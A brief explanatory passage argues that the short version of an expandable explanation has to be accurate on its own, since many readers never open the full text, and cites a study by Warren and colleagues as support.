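The short version of an expandable explanation has to make sense by itself, because many people won't open the rest. More than 40% of the people who received explanations in Warren and colleagues' study left at least one document unopened. If the short version drops a word such as "didn't", only people who read the full text can find the mistake.
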